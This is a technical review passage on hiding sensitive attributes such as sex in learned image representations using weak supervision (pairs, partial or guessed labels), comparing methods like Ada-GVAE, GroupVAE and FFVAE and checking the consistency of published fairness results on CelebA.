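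## How can a model learn to hide an attribute from weaker information than labels?

When not every training photograph is labeled for sex, a developer has to rely on weaker information, and each kind calls for a different method.

### Four kinds of weak supervision

| Supervision | What the developer knows about sex | How methods use it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Two photographs show people of the same sex, but not which sex | They make part of the two representations agree |
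| Partial labels | The sex of the person in, say, 1,000 of 160,000 photographs | They learn from the labelled photographs and often fill in the rest |
| Guessed labels | Another model's guess for each photograph | They use the guess in place of the label |
| None | Nothing | They help whichever examples the model handles worst, or try to separate every factor in the images |

Some methods combine partial and guessed labels. *CGL*, which *An Attention-based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning* (2024) uses in its comparisons, relies on an auxiliary model to make up for missing labels. In *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021), imprecise labels for 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of the data were enough to separate the factors in seven datasets of simple images. *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (2024) cites several methods that use guessed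 labels and several that use no labels.

Definitions of weak supervision vary. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) count a label for one factor on every image as weak supervision, because the other factors have no labels. If that factor is sex, and sex is what the encoder must hide, the developer has full supervision of A. The paper also describes ranked pairs, in which the developer knows which of two images has more of a given factor. Ranked pairs would suit age, since it is easier to say which of two people looks older than to estimate either person's age.

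Pairs are attractive because they can come without labels. Two frames of a video usually show the same person, so they share that person's sex, age and ethnicity even if nobody has recorded these attributes.

### Why photographs alone are not enough

Methods that get no information about A would ideally learn a disentangled representation, which gives each factor behind the photographs, such as sex, smile and lighting, its own coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independent photographs aren't enough to identify this representation without further assumptions about the model and the data.

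A small example shows why. Suppose two independent standard Gaussian factors generate every photograph: s, how feminine the face looks, and m, how broadly the person smiles. Now define two new coordinates:

u₁ = (s + m) / √2 and u₂ = (s − m) / √2

u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians, and a decoder can recover s and m from them exactly. A model built on u₁ and u₂ therefore produces the same photographs, equally often, as a model built on s and m, so nobody can tell from any number of photographs which model is true. But deleting one coordinate can hide sex only in the model built on s and m. In the other model, whichever coordinate remains still has a correlation of 0.71 with s.

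The theorem applies to two or more independent factors, and their distributions don't have to be Gaussian. Any such set of factors can be recombined in infinitely many ways so that every new coordinate depends on every old factor, while the overall distribution stays the same. An unsupervised method that finds the right coordinates for one of these equivalent models therefore has the wrong ones for another.

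The result doesn't rule out success in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real images may have structure that leads some models to the right solution. To test this, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six unsupervised methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method, and there seemed to be no way to identify the good models without labels. As the penalty grew, most methods made the coordinates of random draws from the encoder less correlated but the coordinates of the means more correlated. This may partly explain why FFVAE's means gave worse disparities than its random draws.

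Representations learned this way can also lead to unfair predictions when sex and the target are unrelated. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on such models in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, with one factor as the target and an independent one as the sensitive attribute. On five of seven datasets, the sensitive factor could shift the distribution of predictions by as much as 15 to 25 per cent.

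### What pairs add

Suppose two photographs both have s = 1, but the first person is smiling (m = 0.4) and the second is not (m = −1). In the model built on s and m, the first coordinate stays at 1 and only the second changes. In the recombined model, both coordinates change, u₁ from 0.99 to 0 and u₂ from 0.42 to 1.41. The developer can therefore rule out the recombined model by requiring that some coordinate stay the same whenever a pair shares a factor.

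Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, turned this idea into a theorem. It makes these assumptions:

- The factors are continuous, independent of one another and identically distributed.
- The second image in a pair keeps some of the first image's factors and draws new values for the others.
- The number of redrawn factors is the same for every pair, and the developer knows it. She doesn't need to know which factors they are.
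- For every factor, there is some chance that two pairs drawn at random have only that factor in common among the ones they share.
- Each image corresponds to exactly one combination of factor values, and the mapping between the two is smooth in both directions.

The fourth assumption makes it possible to isolate each factor. If one pair shares sex and smile and another shares sex and lighting, then only sex is common to both. If every pair shared both sex and lighting, the model could not use the pairs to separate the two.

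Under these assumptions, and with unlimited pairs, any model that has the same structure and exactly reproduces the distribution of pairs must be disentangled, meaning that each of its coordinates is a relabelled version of one true factor, perhaps stretched or flipped. It remains unknown which coordinate matches which factor, so a developer who wants to remove sex from the representation would still need a few labels to find its coordinate.

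Several of the assumptions don't hold for faces. CelebA records sex as binary rather than continuous, and sex correlates with most of the other labels. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in practice and use the theorem mainly to guide algorithm design.

Shu and colleagues give a guarantee that allows discrete and correlated factors, but it requires the developer to know which factor each pair shares. They also show that pairs sharing only sex are not enough to separate sex from the other factors. A model that reproduces such pairs must have a sensitive part that corresponds exactly to sex, but the meaning of the rest of the representation can still depend on sex. Suppose half of the women and half of the men smile. A model could use a second coordinate that is 1 for smiling women and for men who are not smiling. It would reproduce every same-sex pair perfectly,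 but nobody could tell from the second coordinate whether a person is smiling without knowing their sex.

Pairs matched on smiling rule this model out, because two people who both smile must have the same second coordinate, and in this model their second coordinates differ if one is a woman and the other a man. With pairs for both parts, the guarantee is complete. In practice, models often did well without this guarantee. Across 864 models trained on computer-drawn scenes, when a model's coordinate for a factor reliably controlled that factor, it also tended not to affect the other factors. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the models, since the supervision does not guarantee it.

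### Averaging the shared part: ML-VAE and GVAE

ML-VAE and GVAE are variational autoencoders that split the representation into a shared part, which is the same for everyone in a group, and an individual part. The developer needs to know only which photographs belong together. For a group of photographs, training works as follows:

1. The encoder gives each photograph a Gaussian for the shared part and another for the individual part.
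2. The method combines the shared Gaussians of the whole group into one.
3. The decoder rebuilds each photograph from the combined shared part and that photograph's own individual part.
4. The KL term charges for the shared part once and for every individual part separately.

If five photographs in a group all show women, the encoder is penalized five times for storing "woman" in the individual parts but only once for storing it in the shared part. Training therefore pushes it to put whatever the group has in common into the shared part. Whether a face is smiling varies within the group and has to be stored in the individual parts, because a single shared value can't describe both a smiling and a neutral face.

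The two methods differ in how they combine the Gaussians. GVAE, from *A simple probabilistic deep generative model for learning generalizable disentangled representations* (Hosoya, 2018), averages the means and averages the variances. ML-VAE, from *Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder* (Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin, 2017), multiplies the Gaussians together, which for two photographs gives

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² and μ = σ² (μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂²)

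Suppose one photograph's encoding has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 1, and the other's has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.25. GVAE gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.625. ML-VAE gives a mean of 0.68 and a variance of 0.2, because it gives more weight to the encoding with the lower variance. Each photograph added to the group lowers the variance of ML-VAE's shared part.

Gaining that extra certainty makes training harder, because it requires dividing by network outputs. Hosoya often saw ML-VAE end up with all means at zero, so that the shared part held no information, or with all variances at one. GVAE had neither problem and was better on average at recognising new people from a few photographs, although the best ML-VAE runs matched it.

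Neither method forces the shared information out of the individual part. In Hosoya's experiments, the individual part had to be very small, with 3 coordinates against 100 for the shared part, or it learned everything and the shared part became empty. If the groups are women and men, the individual part can't be that small, because the shared part needs to hold only sex and the individual part must hold everything else about the face. But if the shared part is left empty, sex ends up in the individual part, which the downstream classifier will use.

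Grouping by person suits these methods better. Bouchacourt and colleagues worked with 811,792 celebrity photographs grouped by identity. A person's sex is the same in nearly all of their photographs, so it should end up in the shared part without anyone labelling it. A smile classifier could then use only the individual part. But the individual part would also lose everything else that stays constant about a person, so it would be useless for predicting baldness.

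### Guessing what a pair shares: Ada-GVAE

ML-VAE and GVAE assume that the developer knows which factors a pair shares. Ada-GVAE, the main method in the 2020 paper by Locatello and colleagues, works this out from the encodings:

1. The encoder turns both images into Gaussians, one for each coordinate.
2. For each coordinate i, the method calculates δᵢ, the KL divergence between the two images' Gaussians.
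3. It treats the coordinates with the smallest divergences as shared. If the developer doesn't know how many factors changed, the cut-off is halfway between the largest and the smallest δ.
4. It averages the shared coordinates as GVAE does and leaves the others unchanged.
5. The decoder rebuilds both images, and the loss is that of a β-VAE, summed over the two.

With divergences of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 1.10, the cut-off is 0.56, so the method averages the first three coordinates and keeps the fourth separate. Training on the pair then pushes the encoder to make the first three agree more closely.

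The cut-off can be wrong when several factors change by different amounts. If the third divergence were 0.40 because the lighting had also changed a little, the method would still average that coordinate and erase a real difference. Even with a disentangled encoder, the rule is certain to find the right number of changes only when one factor changes, because the smaller of two real changes can fall below half of the larger one. Locatello and colleagues write that it always finds the right number in that case, however many factors change. The method also treats at least one coordinate as shared unless all the divergences are equal, so it needs pairs that have something in common.

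Locatello and colleagues tested more than 15,000 models on five image datasets, including photographs of a robot arm. They found that Ada-GVAE separated the factors better than unsupervised methods, and that it worked best when few factors changed. The training loss was also a good guide to which models were disentangled, so a developer could choose a good one without labels, which did not seem possible with unsupervised methods.

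GVAE generally beat Ada-GVAE when it was given exactly which factor had changed. It did much worse when it was given only one changed factor but others had changed too. Incorrect assumptions about pairs can therefore be more harmful than no knowledge, and with real photographs it is hard to be sure that nothing else has changed.

*Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) tested Ada-GVAE on more realistic images, with less favourable results. The images were renderings of a teapot with ten factors, such as position, spotlight and hue. Ada-GVAE separated the factors fairly well but failed to recover their values. Contrastive and similar methods trained on the same kind of pairs recovered the values well but mixed the factors together more.

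### Pulling the shared parts together: GroupVAE

GroupVAE, from Tran and colleagues, replaces averaging with a penalty. Each representation has a sensitive part and a non-sensitive part, and the developer knows which of the two a pair shares. For two photographs x and x′ that share part g, the loss is

L = L_VAE(x) + L_VAE(x′) + γ KL( q(z_g | x) ‖ q(z_g | x′) )

The first two terms are the ordinary variational autoencoder losses. The third is large when the encoder gives the two photographs different Gaussians for the part they share. For one coordinate, with means μ and μ′ and standard deviations σ and σ′, it equals

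ln(σ′/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ′)² ) / (2σ′²) − ½

Suppose two photographs of women have means of 0.2 and 0.8 in the sensitive coordinate, both with a variance of 1. The logarithm term is zero, and the other terms come to (1 + 0.36)/2 − 0.5 = 0.18. With γ = 16, one of the values Tran and colleagues tried, this adds 2.88 to the loss. The penalty is zero only when the two encodings are identical.

In GVAE, the decoder would get the average, 0.5, for both photographs. Tran and colleagues object that the encoder can still give 0.2 to one woman and 0.8 to another, and a later classifier will get these separate values because it takes one photograph at a time. Locatello and colleagues defend averaging as a hard constraint, since two images can't convey more than one value for each shared coordinate during training. Both points are right, but the encodings of single photographs matter more for a fair classifier,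 which favours the penalty.

The encoder can also minimize the penalty without hiding the attribute if every pair shares the same part. For example, if the two people in each pair are always of the same sex, the encoder can give everyone the same sensitive part, which makes the penalty zero, and store sex in the non-sensitive part, where nothing penalizes it. GroupVAE prevents this by choosing at random, for each training example, whether its partner shares the sensitive part or the non-sensitive part.

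The model learns to hide sex mainly from the pairs that share the non-sensitive part. For example, a pair might show a smiling woman and a smiling man who share all their non-sensitive attributes. If the non-sensitive part encoded sex with a mean of 1 for women and −1 for men and a variance of 1, the penalty for this pair would be 2² / 2 = 2, or 32 after multiplying by γ = 16. The encoder can avoid this penalty by leaving sex out of the non-sensitive part. The decoder still needs the person's sex to rebuild the face, so training encourages the encoder to store it in the sensitive part instead.

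Tran and colleagues tested the separation on three synthetic datasets with a score called group-MIG. For each group of factors, it compares how much information about the group is in the part of the representation meant for it with how much is in the other part. Higher is better.

| Dataset | ML-VAE | GVAE | GroupVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Cars | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
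| dSprites | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

On 3D Shapes, one GVAE model put almost everything into the individual part, leaving only a little information about object type in the shared part. Hosoya had warned about this collapse and had found that the individual part had to be far smaller than the shared one. Tran and colleagues gave both parts five coordinates, which made the collapse likely. GroupVAE's advantage is therefore partly that it works with parts of equal size, which is useful when the non-sensitive part has to describe a whole face.

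GroupVAE has no term that makes its two parts independent of each other. For this purpose, an earlier version, described in *Weakly-Supervised Group Disentanglement Using Total Correlation* (Tran, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, 2021), combined the same KL penalty with a total correlation penalty, which a discriminator estimated as in FFVAE. Dropping the total correlation penalty avoids training a second network, but then only the pairs keep sex out of the non-sensitive part.

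### How weak is pair supervision?

A method that learns from pairs can still need labels to form them. GroupVAE draws each partner at random from all the images with the same values for the shared factors. Pairing CelebA photographs by sex this way requires the labels, because the developer must know which photographs belong to the same group. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs group labels for the entire dataset.

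For an attribute with two values, knowing whether any two examples match is almost full supervision. If a developer knows whether any two photographs show people of the same sex, they can sort the dataset into two piles. A single label then reveals which pile is which, and a method that only hides sex doesn't need that label. Pair supervision is much weaker if each photograph belongs to just one pair. With 80,000 separate same-sex pairs, the developer knows that the two people in each pair match, but not whether they match the people in any other pair. Video frames and photographs grouped by person give this weaker kind of information, as long as the developer doesn't link the groups.

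### From separated parts to a fair classifier

Tran and colleagues build a fair classifier in two steps:

1. They train GroupVAE on pairs that share either the sensitive or the non-sensitive attributes.
2. They encode each photograph, keep only the mean of the non-sensitive part, and train a small network on it to predict the target. This step uses a target label for every photograph.

Once trained, the classifier needs only the photograph. The sensitive part of the representation is necessary during training because it gives the encoder a place to store information about the person's sex, but nobody uses that part afterwards.

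The encoder can lower the KL penalty by adding noise instead of bringing two means together, because the penalty measures their difference relative to their variance. If two photographs have means of 0.5 and −0.5 in a non-sensitive coordinate, the penalty is 0.5 when the variance is 1 and only 0.125 when it is 4. The noise doesn't affect a classifier that uses the means, so sex could remain easy to recover. The ordinary KL term discourages large variances, but with a large γ, adding noise can still lower the total loss.

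Ada-GVAE, by contrast, doesn't mark any coordinate as sensitive. If sex has its own coordinate and is unrelated to the target, the best possible classifier ignores that coordinate. Locatello and colleagues (2019) make this argument for disentangled representations. They assume that the target and the sensitive attribute are independent, and leave the case where they are not for later work. If smiling is more common among women, the coordinate for sex helps to predict a smile whenever the photograph is unclear, so an accurate classifier will use it. A developer must then find and delete that coordinate, which takes at least a few labels.

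### What pairs do not guarantee when the target and the attribute are correlated

In the smile example, 30 per cent of the photographs show smiling women, 20 per cent neutral women, 20 per cent smiling men and 30 per cent neutral men. A model with separate, independent coordinates for sex and smile would generate each group 25 per cent of the time, which doesn't fit the data. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that if the true factors are continuous and correlated, and the model's prior treats its coordinates as independent, a model that fits the data perfectly must mix the factors.

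GroupVAE, like the other three methods, uses an independent prior, so fitting the data works against the separation that the pairs are meant to produce. Shu and colleagues avoid this conflict in their theory by letting the model's coordinates be correlated.

Träuble and colleagues measured the effect by adding correlations to synthetic images and training 4,260 models. On 3D Shapes, unsupervised models had an entanglement score of 0.08 for object size and viewing angle when the two were independent, and 0.38 when they were strongly correlated. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor largely solved the problem. Ada-GVAE, trained this way, often separated the factors perfectly however strong the correlation was, and its representations were also fairer. The pairs preserved the correlation, so when one of the correlated factors changed, its new value came from the range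 that was plausible given the other.

Perfect separation still wouldn't give demographic parity. If the non-sensitive part records the smile exactly and nothing else related to sex, a perfect smile classifier has a ΔDP equal to the difference in smiling rates between the sexes. Training on pairs removes the information about sex that isn't part of the target, but a developer who wants parity also needs a penalty that removes some information about the smile.

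Strong correlations between the target and the sensitive attribute also make the pairs less useful for hiding that attribute. In the smile example, two random people who both smile are of different sexes 48 per cent of the time, almost as often as if smiling and sex were unrelated, so the penalty on recording sex remains strong. But about 99 per cent of the CelebA photographs labelled as showing heavy makeup show women. If pairs must match on heavy makeup, at most about 2 per cent of the pairs with makeup would include both a woman and a man. The encoder could record sex in the non-sensitive part of the representation of these faces and almost never be penalised.

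The photographs in a pair can also differ in ways the labels don't record. Two people with the same labels for smiling, hats and glasses still have different faces, poses and backgrounds. The penalty pushes the encoder to remove these differences from the non-sensitive part along with sex, although the decoder needs them. Träuble and colleagues could avoid this because a computer can draw the same scene twice with one factor changed. They note that changing a person's sex or race in this way may be impossible.

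## Do representations learned from pairs match fully supervised ones?

Tran and colleagues trained GroupVAE on pairs and FFVAE on labels for the sensitive attributes, and report that GroupVAE did better. This seems to be the only published experiment that compares the two approaches on a fairness task, so the claim rests largely on its results. Some of those results are arithmetically impossible, and most of the rest come from tests too easy to show a difference between the methods. Other studies show that pairs are much better than no supervision, but they don't compare pairs with full supervision.

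### GroupVAE against FFVAE

The comparison has three tasks. One uses drawn shapes from Tran and colleagues' own version of DSpritesUnfair, with horizontal position as the target. The other two use CelebA, with "bald" and "attractive" as targets. For each task the procedure was roughly this:

1. Train FFVAE encoders over a grid of 36 settings, with six values of α from 0 to 1,000 and six of γ from 10 to 100. GroupVAE has only one weight to tune, apparently over the six values from 1 to 64 that Tran and colleagues used in their tests of separation.
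2. Repeat every setting with five random seeds.
3. Train a small network to predict the target from the mean of the non-sensitive part.
4. Keep the model with the best FairGap (accuracy minus the average ΔDP) on the validation images, and measure it on the test images.

Two ordinary classifiers, a fully connected network (MLP) and a small convolutional network (CNN), were trained directly on the images. The figures are averages over five runs.

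| Target | Method | Accuracy (%) | ΔDP for each sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | MLP | 99.07 | shape 0.007, scale 0.008 |
| Position | CNN | 99.04 | shape 0.002, scale 0.002 |
| Position | FFVAE | 98.60 | shape 0.004, scale 0.004 |
| Position | GroupVAE | 99.18 | shape 0.002, scale 0.002 |
| Bald | MLP | 97.89 | male 0.99, young 0.99 |
| Bald | CNN | 98.46 | male 0.95, young 0.93 |
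| Bald | FFVAE | 97.79 | male 0.04, young 0.04 |
| Bald | GroupVAE | 98.23 | male 0.01, young 0.02 |
| Attractive | MLP | 77.24 | big nose 0.09, makeup 0.15, male 0.06, lipstick 0.04 |
| Attractive | CNN | 79.90 | big nose 0.11, makeup 0.15, male 0.03, lipstick 0.06 |
| Attractive | FFVAE | 97.75 | big nose 0.03, makeup 0.02, male 0.03, lipstick 0.03 |
| Attractive | GroupVAE | 97.88 | big nose 0.01, makeup 0.02, male 0.02, lipstick 0.01 |

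At face value, GroupVAE beats FFVAE on every measure except for one tie on heavy makeup. Parts of the design are sound. Choosing models on validation data avoids the selection problem described earlier, and FFVAE's larger grid gave it more chances of a good result than GroupVAE had. That grid also covers settings with γ well below α, where Creager and colleagues found the best separation.

The weakness is that each method is represented by only one trade-off between accuracy and fairness. FairGap gives a point of ΔDP the same weight as a point of accuracy. On the best front that the labels allow, closing the gap between two groups by one point lowers accuracy by at most half a point, because the loss equals the smaller group's share. With one sensitive attribute, the fairest end of that front therefore always scores best on FairGap. A user who cared more about accuracy can't tell which method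 would suit her, although 36 FFVAE encoders would have been enough to draw a front.

### "Attractive": an accuracy that parity rules out

Both fair methods predict "attractive" with about 97.8 per cent accuracy, 18 points higher than a CNN given the whole photograph. Such a large gain is strange, because hiding sex removes information useful for this task. Better networks don't explain it, since the ResNet-18 that Park and colleagues trained for this label reached only 79.6 per cent.

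The base-rate bound shows that GroupVAE's accuracy and ΔDP for this label are inconsistent. The base-rate gap between the sexes is 0.40 and ΔDP is 0.02, so men's and women's error rates must add up to at least 0.38. But an accuracy of 97.88 per cent leaves an overall error of only 2.12 per cent. The sum would be largest if all those errors fell on men, who make up 42 per cent of the photographs, and even then it would be only 0.05. FFVAE's figures are inconsistent too, with a sum of at most 0.05 against a minimum of 0.37.

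GroupVAE's result would mean about 420 mistakes on the 19,962 test images, whereas a classifier with its ΔDP must make at least about 3,200. The test set's base rates may differ slightly from the training set's, but GroupVAE's result would require a base-rate gap of 0.07 or less in the test set.

Even without the parity bound, CelebA's contradictory labels would limit accuracy on near-duplicate photographs to about 95 per cent.

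The most likely explanation is that the two accuracies reported for "attractive", 97.75 and 97.88 per cent, belong to another label. According to Yumi's Blog, 2.24 per cent of CelebA photographs are labelled "bald", so a classifier that always answers "not bald" is right 97.76 per cent of the time. The small gaps fit as well, since a classifier that almost never answers "yes" can't treat any two groups very differently. This is an inference from the published numbers, and only the original code or logs could confirm it.

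The ordinary classifiers' results on this task also look doubtful. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for both sexes, which makes it 80 per cent accurate. It predicts "attractive" for 61 per cent of women and 37 per cent of men, a ΔDP of 0.24. The CNN has the same accuracy but a reported ΔDP of 0.03, although nothing in its training encouraged parity. The base-rate bound allows up to about 84 per cent accuracy at that gap, so the result is possible, but it is very unlikely to happen by chance.

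### "Bald": gaps that accuracy rules out

The ordinary classifiers have the opposite problem on the "bald" task, where their gaps are far too large to fit their reported accuracy. Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image datasets, lists 84,434 photographs of men among CelebA's 202,598. About 4,540 photographs, or 2.24 per cent, have the label "bald". The CNN's reported ΔDP between men and women is 0.95, which would require it to call at least 95 per cent of the men bald, or about 80,200 photographs. At most 4,540 of those predictions could be right, so at least 75,700 would be wrong. Accuracy could then not exceed 63 per cent, but the reported figure is 98.46 per cent.

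The age gap fails the same check. Dataset Ninja lists 156,734 photographs labelled "young", which leaves 45,864 without the label. For a ΔDP of 0.93, the CNN would have to classify at least 42,650 of those as bald, which would limit its accuracy to 81 per cent.

A calculation error could explain these values. If the reported numbers for the ordinary classifiers are one minus the gap, the CNN's true gaps would be 0.05 for sex and 0.07 for age, and the MLP's would be 0.01 for both. Those gaps are plausible. If nearly all bald people in CelebA are men, about 5 per cent of the men are bald, so an accurate classifier should have a ΔDP for sex near 0.05. The ordinary MLP would then be about as fair as GroupVAE and a third of a point less accurate, and there would no longer be evidence that fair training removed an "extremely biased" classification.

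Nothing shows that the figures for the two fair methods on "bald" are wrong, but they are a poor guide to quality. If both methods call almost no women bald, GroupVAE's ΔDP of 0.01 between the sexes means that it calls only about 1 per cent of men bald, and FFVAE's 0.04 means that it calls about 4 per cent bald. About 5 per cent of men are bald, so GroupVAE would find at most a quarter of them. FFVAE's accuracy is almost the same as that of always answering "no", so about half of the men it calls bald must be bald, and it would find nearly 40 per cent of the bald men. FFVAE therefore probably detects baldness better than GroupVAE, although it did worse in this comparison.

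FairGap favors models that rarely answer "yes". On the baldness task, GroupVAE scores 0.967 and FFVAE 0.938, but a model that always answered "not bald" would score higher than both, at 0.978.

### Shapes with almost no gap to remove

The ordinary classifiers are already fair on the drawn shapes, apparently because shape and position hardly correlate in the test images. The CNN and GroupVAE both have gaps of 0.002, and the MLP has the largest gap of any method, at 0.008.

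Chance alone would produce gaps of this size. If the test set is a random 15 per cent of about 700,000 images in which shape and position are independent, it has roughly 105,000 images, a third of them squares. The share of shapes on the right would then typically differ by 0.002 to 0.003 between squares and other shapes. A perfect classifier's ΔDP would equal that difference, so GroupVAE, FFVAE and the CNN are all about as fair as a perfect classifier.

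GroupVAE's accuracy is 0.58 points higher than FFVAE's, about four times the standard error of the difference, so the difference is probably real. But this is accuracy in predicting position, and it doesn't measure how well either method hides shape. The original version of the test, by Creager and colleagues, was harder, and only FFVAE removed most of the gap on it. Nobody seems to have run GroupVAE on that version.

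### Which FFVAE, and how weak the pairs were

The FFVAE in this comparison differs from the original in ways that may have hurt its results. Tran and colleagues describe only the version with a discriminator, which Creager and colleagues had abandoned for CelebA. Tran and colleagues also trained the final classifiers on means instead of random draws, a choice that had widened the gaps in the original CelebA experiment.

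Tran and colleagues also changed the size of the sensitive part, from one coordinate per sensitive attribute to 5 coordinates on the shapes and either 3 or 40 on CelebA. Their tasks have two or four sensitive attributes, and they don't explain how the extra or missing coordinates work. A sensitive part with 40 coordinates can also absorb a lot of the information needed to predict the target, a problem Park and colleagues met when they enlarged the sensitive part.

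The experiment's labels are also inconsistent. According to the appendix, the ordinary classifiers were trained to predict "heavy makeup", but the results are for "bald" and "attractive". Heavy makeup was the target in Creager and colleagues' CelebA experiment, so the sentence in the appendix may be left over from an earlier plan. Training on heavy makeup wouldn't explain the strange gaps, because an accurate classifier for it would have a ΔDP between the sexes of nearly 0.7, and no reported value is close to that.

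The number of runs is puzzling too. Tran and colleagues ran 550 experiments, or 110 settings with five seeds each. FFVAE's full grid on three tasks would take 108 of those settings, leaving two for everything else. Either the grid was incomplete on some tasks, or the two CelebA tasks shared encoders even though their sensitive attributes differ. The appendix lists GVAE and ML-VAE among the models for the fairness experiments, but the paper gives no fairness results for them. Those results would have helped show whether GroupVAE's performance comes from its KL penalty or from the pairs.

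Calling GroupVAE weakly supervised is also generous, since forming its pairs requires group labels for the entire dataset. Some pairs must match on the non-sensitive attributes, whose labels FFVAE does not use. So although GroupVAE's training data shows only that two photographs match, building the pairs took more labels than FFVAE uses.

Tran and colleagues don't list which CelebA labels count as non-sensitive. If baldness, the target, was among them, GroupVAE's encoder learned to give bald people similar representations before anyone trained a classifier, while FFVAE's encoder was trained without that information. Their result would then partly reflect the advantage of training the encoder with information about the target.

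Tran and colleagues posted the preprint in October 2021. No correction, journal or conference version, or independent replication seems to have followed.

### Fairness without any sensitive labels

In their 2019 fairness study, Locatello and colleagues ran larger experiments on simpler images to test how fair predictions are when nobody labels the sensitive attribute. They used the more than 12,600 unsupervised models described earlier. For each model, they took every pair of factors in turn as the target and the sensitive attribute, and trained boosted decision trees to predict the target from 10,000 labelled examples. This gave them more than 90,000 classifiers to measure.

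Their unfairness score compares a classifier's predictions overall with its predictions for each value of the sensitive factor s:

unfairness = average over s of TV( p(Ŷ), p(Ŷ | s) )

Total variation (TV) is another name for the statistical distance between two distributions. Suppose a classifier predicts "smiling" for 70 per cent of women, 30 per cent of men and 50 per cent of everyone. Each group differs from the whole by 0.20, so the unfairness score is 0.20. For two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no prediction, this score is half of ΔDP. The shifts of 15 to 25 per cent described earlier are on this scale, so they can be large disparities.

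The target and the sensitive factor were independent, so a perfect classifier would have had no disparity. Locatello and colleagues prove that, despite this independence, even the best possible classifier can violate demographic parity if the input mixes the factors.

Representations that separated the factors better gave fairer predictions. Higher scores on five of six measures of disentanglement were correlated with lower unfairness on every dataset. Better separation also makes classifiers more accurate, which could have explained the fairer predictions, so Locatello and colleagues compared each model with the five models closest to it in accuracy. The correlation weakened but mostly remained, with exceptions on two datasets. They warn that the correlations depend on which models they trained and might differ for others.

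The separation scores require the true value of every factor, so a developer without labels can't use them to choose a model. One alternative is to train the same kind of classifier on many representations and keep the most accurate classifier. In one test, the classifier chosen this way was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

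The rule depends on the target and the sensitive factor being independent. When the two correlate, as in CelebA's usual tasks, using sex to predict the target raises accuracy, so the most accurate classifier would tend to be unfair.

### Pairs against no supervision

Ada-GVAE gives developers a better way to choose a model, because they can use its training loss to identify well-separated models without labels. In the 2020 study by Locatello and colleagues, the reconstruction error within that loss predicted fair classifications as well as the disentanglement scores did. A developer could train many Ada-GVAE models on pairs of video frames, keep the one with the lowest reconstruction error, and expect it to be among the fairer ones without knowing anyone's sex.

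The weakly supervised models were trained on pairs of images that differed in one factor. Those chosen by reconstruction error gave fairer predictions than unsupervised models chosen by the accuracy rule, which needs target labels. This is about as strong as evidence on synthetic images can be, since it comes from thousands of models across five datasets and many random seeds.

The experiment shows only that pairs beat no supervision. It still doesn't show that they match full supervision, because it includes no method like FFVAE that trains on the sensitive attribute. The target and the sensitive factor were again independent, and two photographs of people rarely differ in exactly one factor.

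### Correlated factors

Träuble and colleagues also measured fairness in their experiments with correlated factors, using one correlated factor as the target and the other as the sensitive attribute. Among the 2,880 models trained without supervision, unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation between the two factors.

They then trained 360 models on pairs. Unfairness fell drastically at every strength of correlation, and occasionally reached zero. Another 1,020 models, trained on pairs drawn in two other ways, showed the same trend. This is the evidence for pairs that is most relevant to CelebA, because it covers the case in which an attribute is hard to hide.

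Träuble and colleagues' score follows Locatello and colleagues (2019), who set the sensitive factor by hand and check whether the predictions change. A score of zero does not mean demographic parity, which even perfect separation of the factors can't give when they correlate. Learning from pairs achieved something closer to equalized odds, since the predictions depended on the target factor alone.

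Träuble and colleagues also repaired unsupervised models afterwards, with a few labels for the two correlated factors. The repair has three steps:

1. Train boosted trees on the labelled images, to find the two coordinates that hold most of the information about the factors.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the true factors from those two coordinates.
3. Replace the two coordinates with the regression's predictions.

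At the strongest correlation, 100 labelled images, less than 0.02 per cent of the dataset, reduced the entanglement score for the two factors from 0.38 to 0.17. With 1,000 labels the score was 0.15, and 10,000 labels gave no further improvement. At a weaker correlation, 100 labels reduced the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the 0.08 of models trained on uncorrelated data.

The linear version of the repair fails when the mixture spans more than two coordinates, or when a factor such as colour has no natural order. A nonlinear regression can help in those cases. Neither the repair nor the training on pairs was compared with a model trained on every label, and Träuble and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to high-resolution images.

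### Skin types and a different meaning of "weak"

The one experiment on photographs of real patients is in *Group-wise Contrastive Bottleneck for Weakly-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Yap and Ng, 2024). It uses Fitzpatrick17k, which has about 16,000 photographs of skin conditions with labels for skin type, and the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. The method, CLRC, splits the representation into six parts, one for each skin type. In each part, contrastive learning pulls together malignant lesions on that skin type, and does the same for benign ones. Photographs of all other skin types share a third label, "ignored". This keeps the features for common skin types from overwhelming those for rare ones.

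The results are in AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. An AUC of 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

| Pretraining | Overall AUC (%) | Worst skin type (%) | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ImageNet | 88.16 | 79.25 | 13.75 |
| SimCLR (no labels) | 89.25 | 74.84 | 20.72 |
| SupCon (lesion labels) | 91.67 | 74.84 | 21.64 |
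| CMC (image matched with labels) | 87.59 | 80.29 | 12.63 |
| CLRC | 88.65 | 84.28 | 8.33 |

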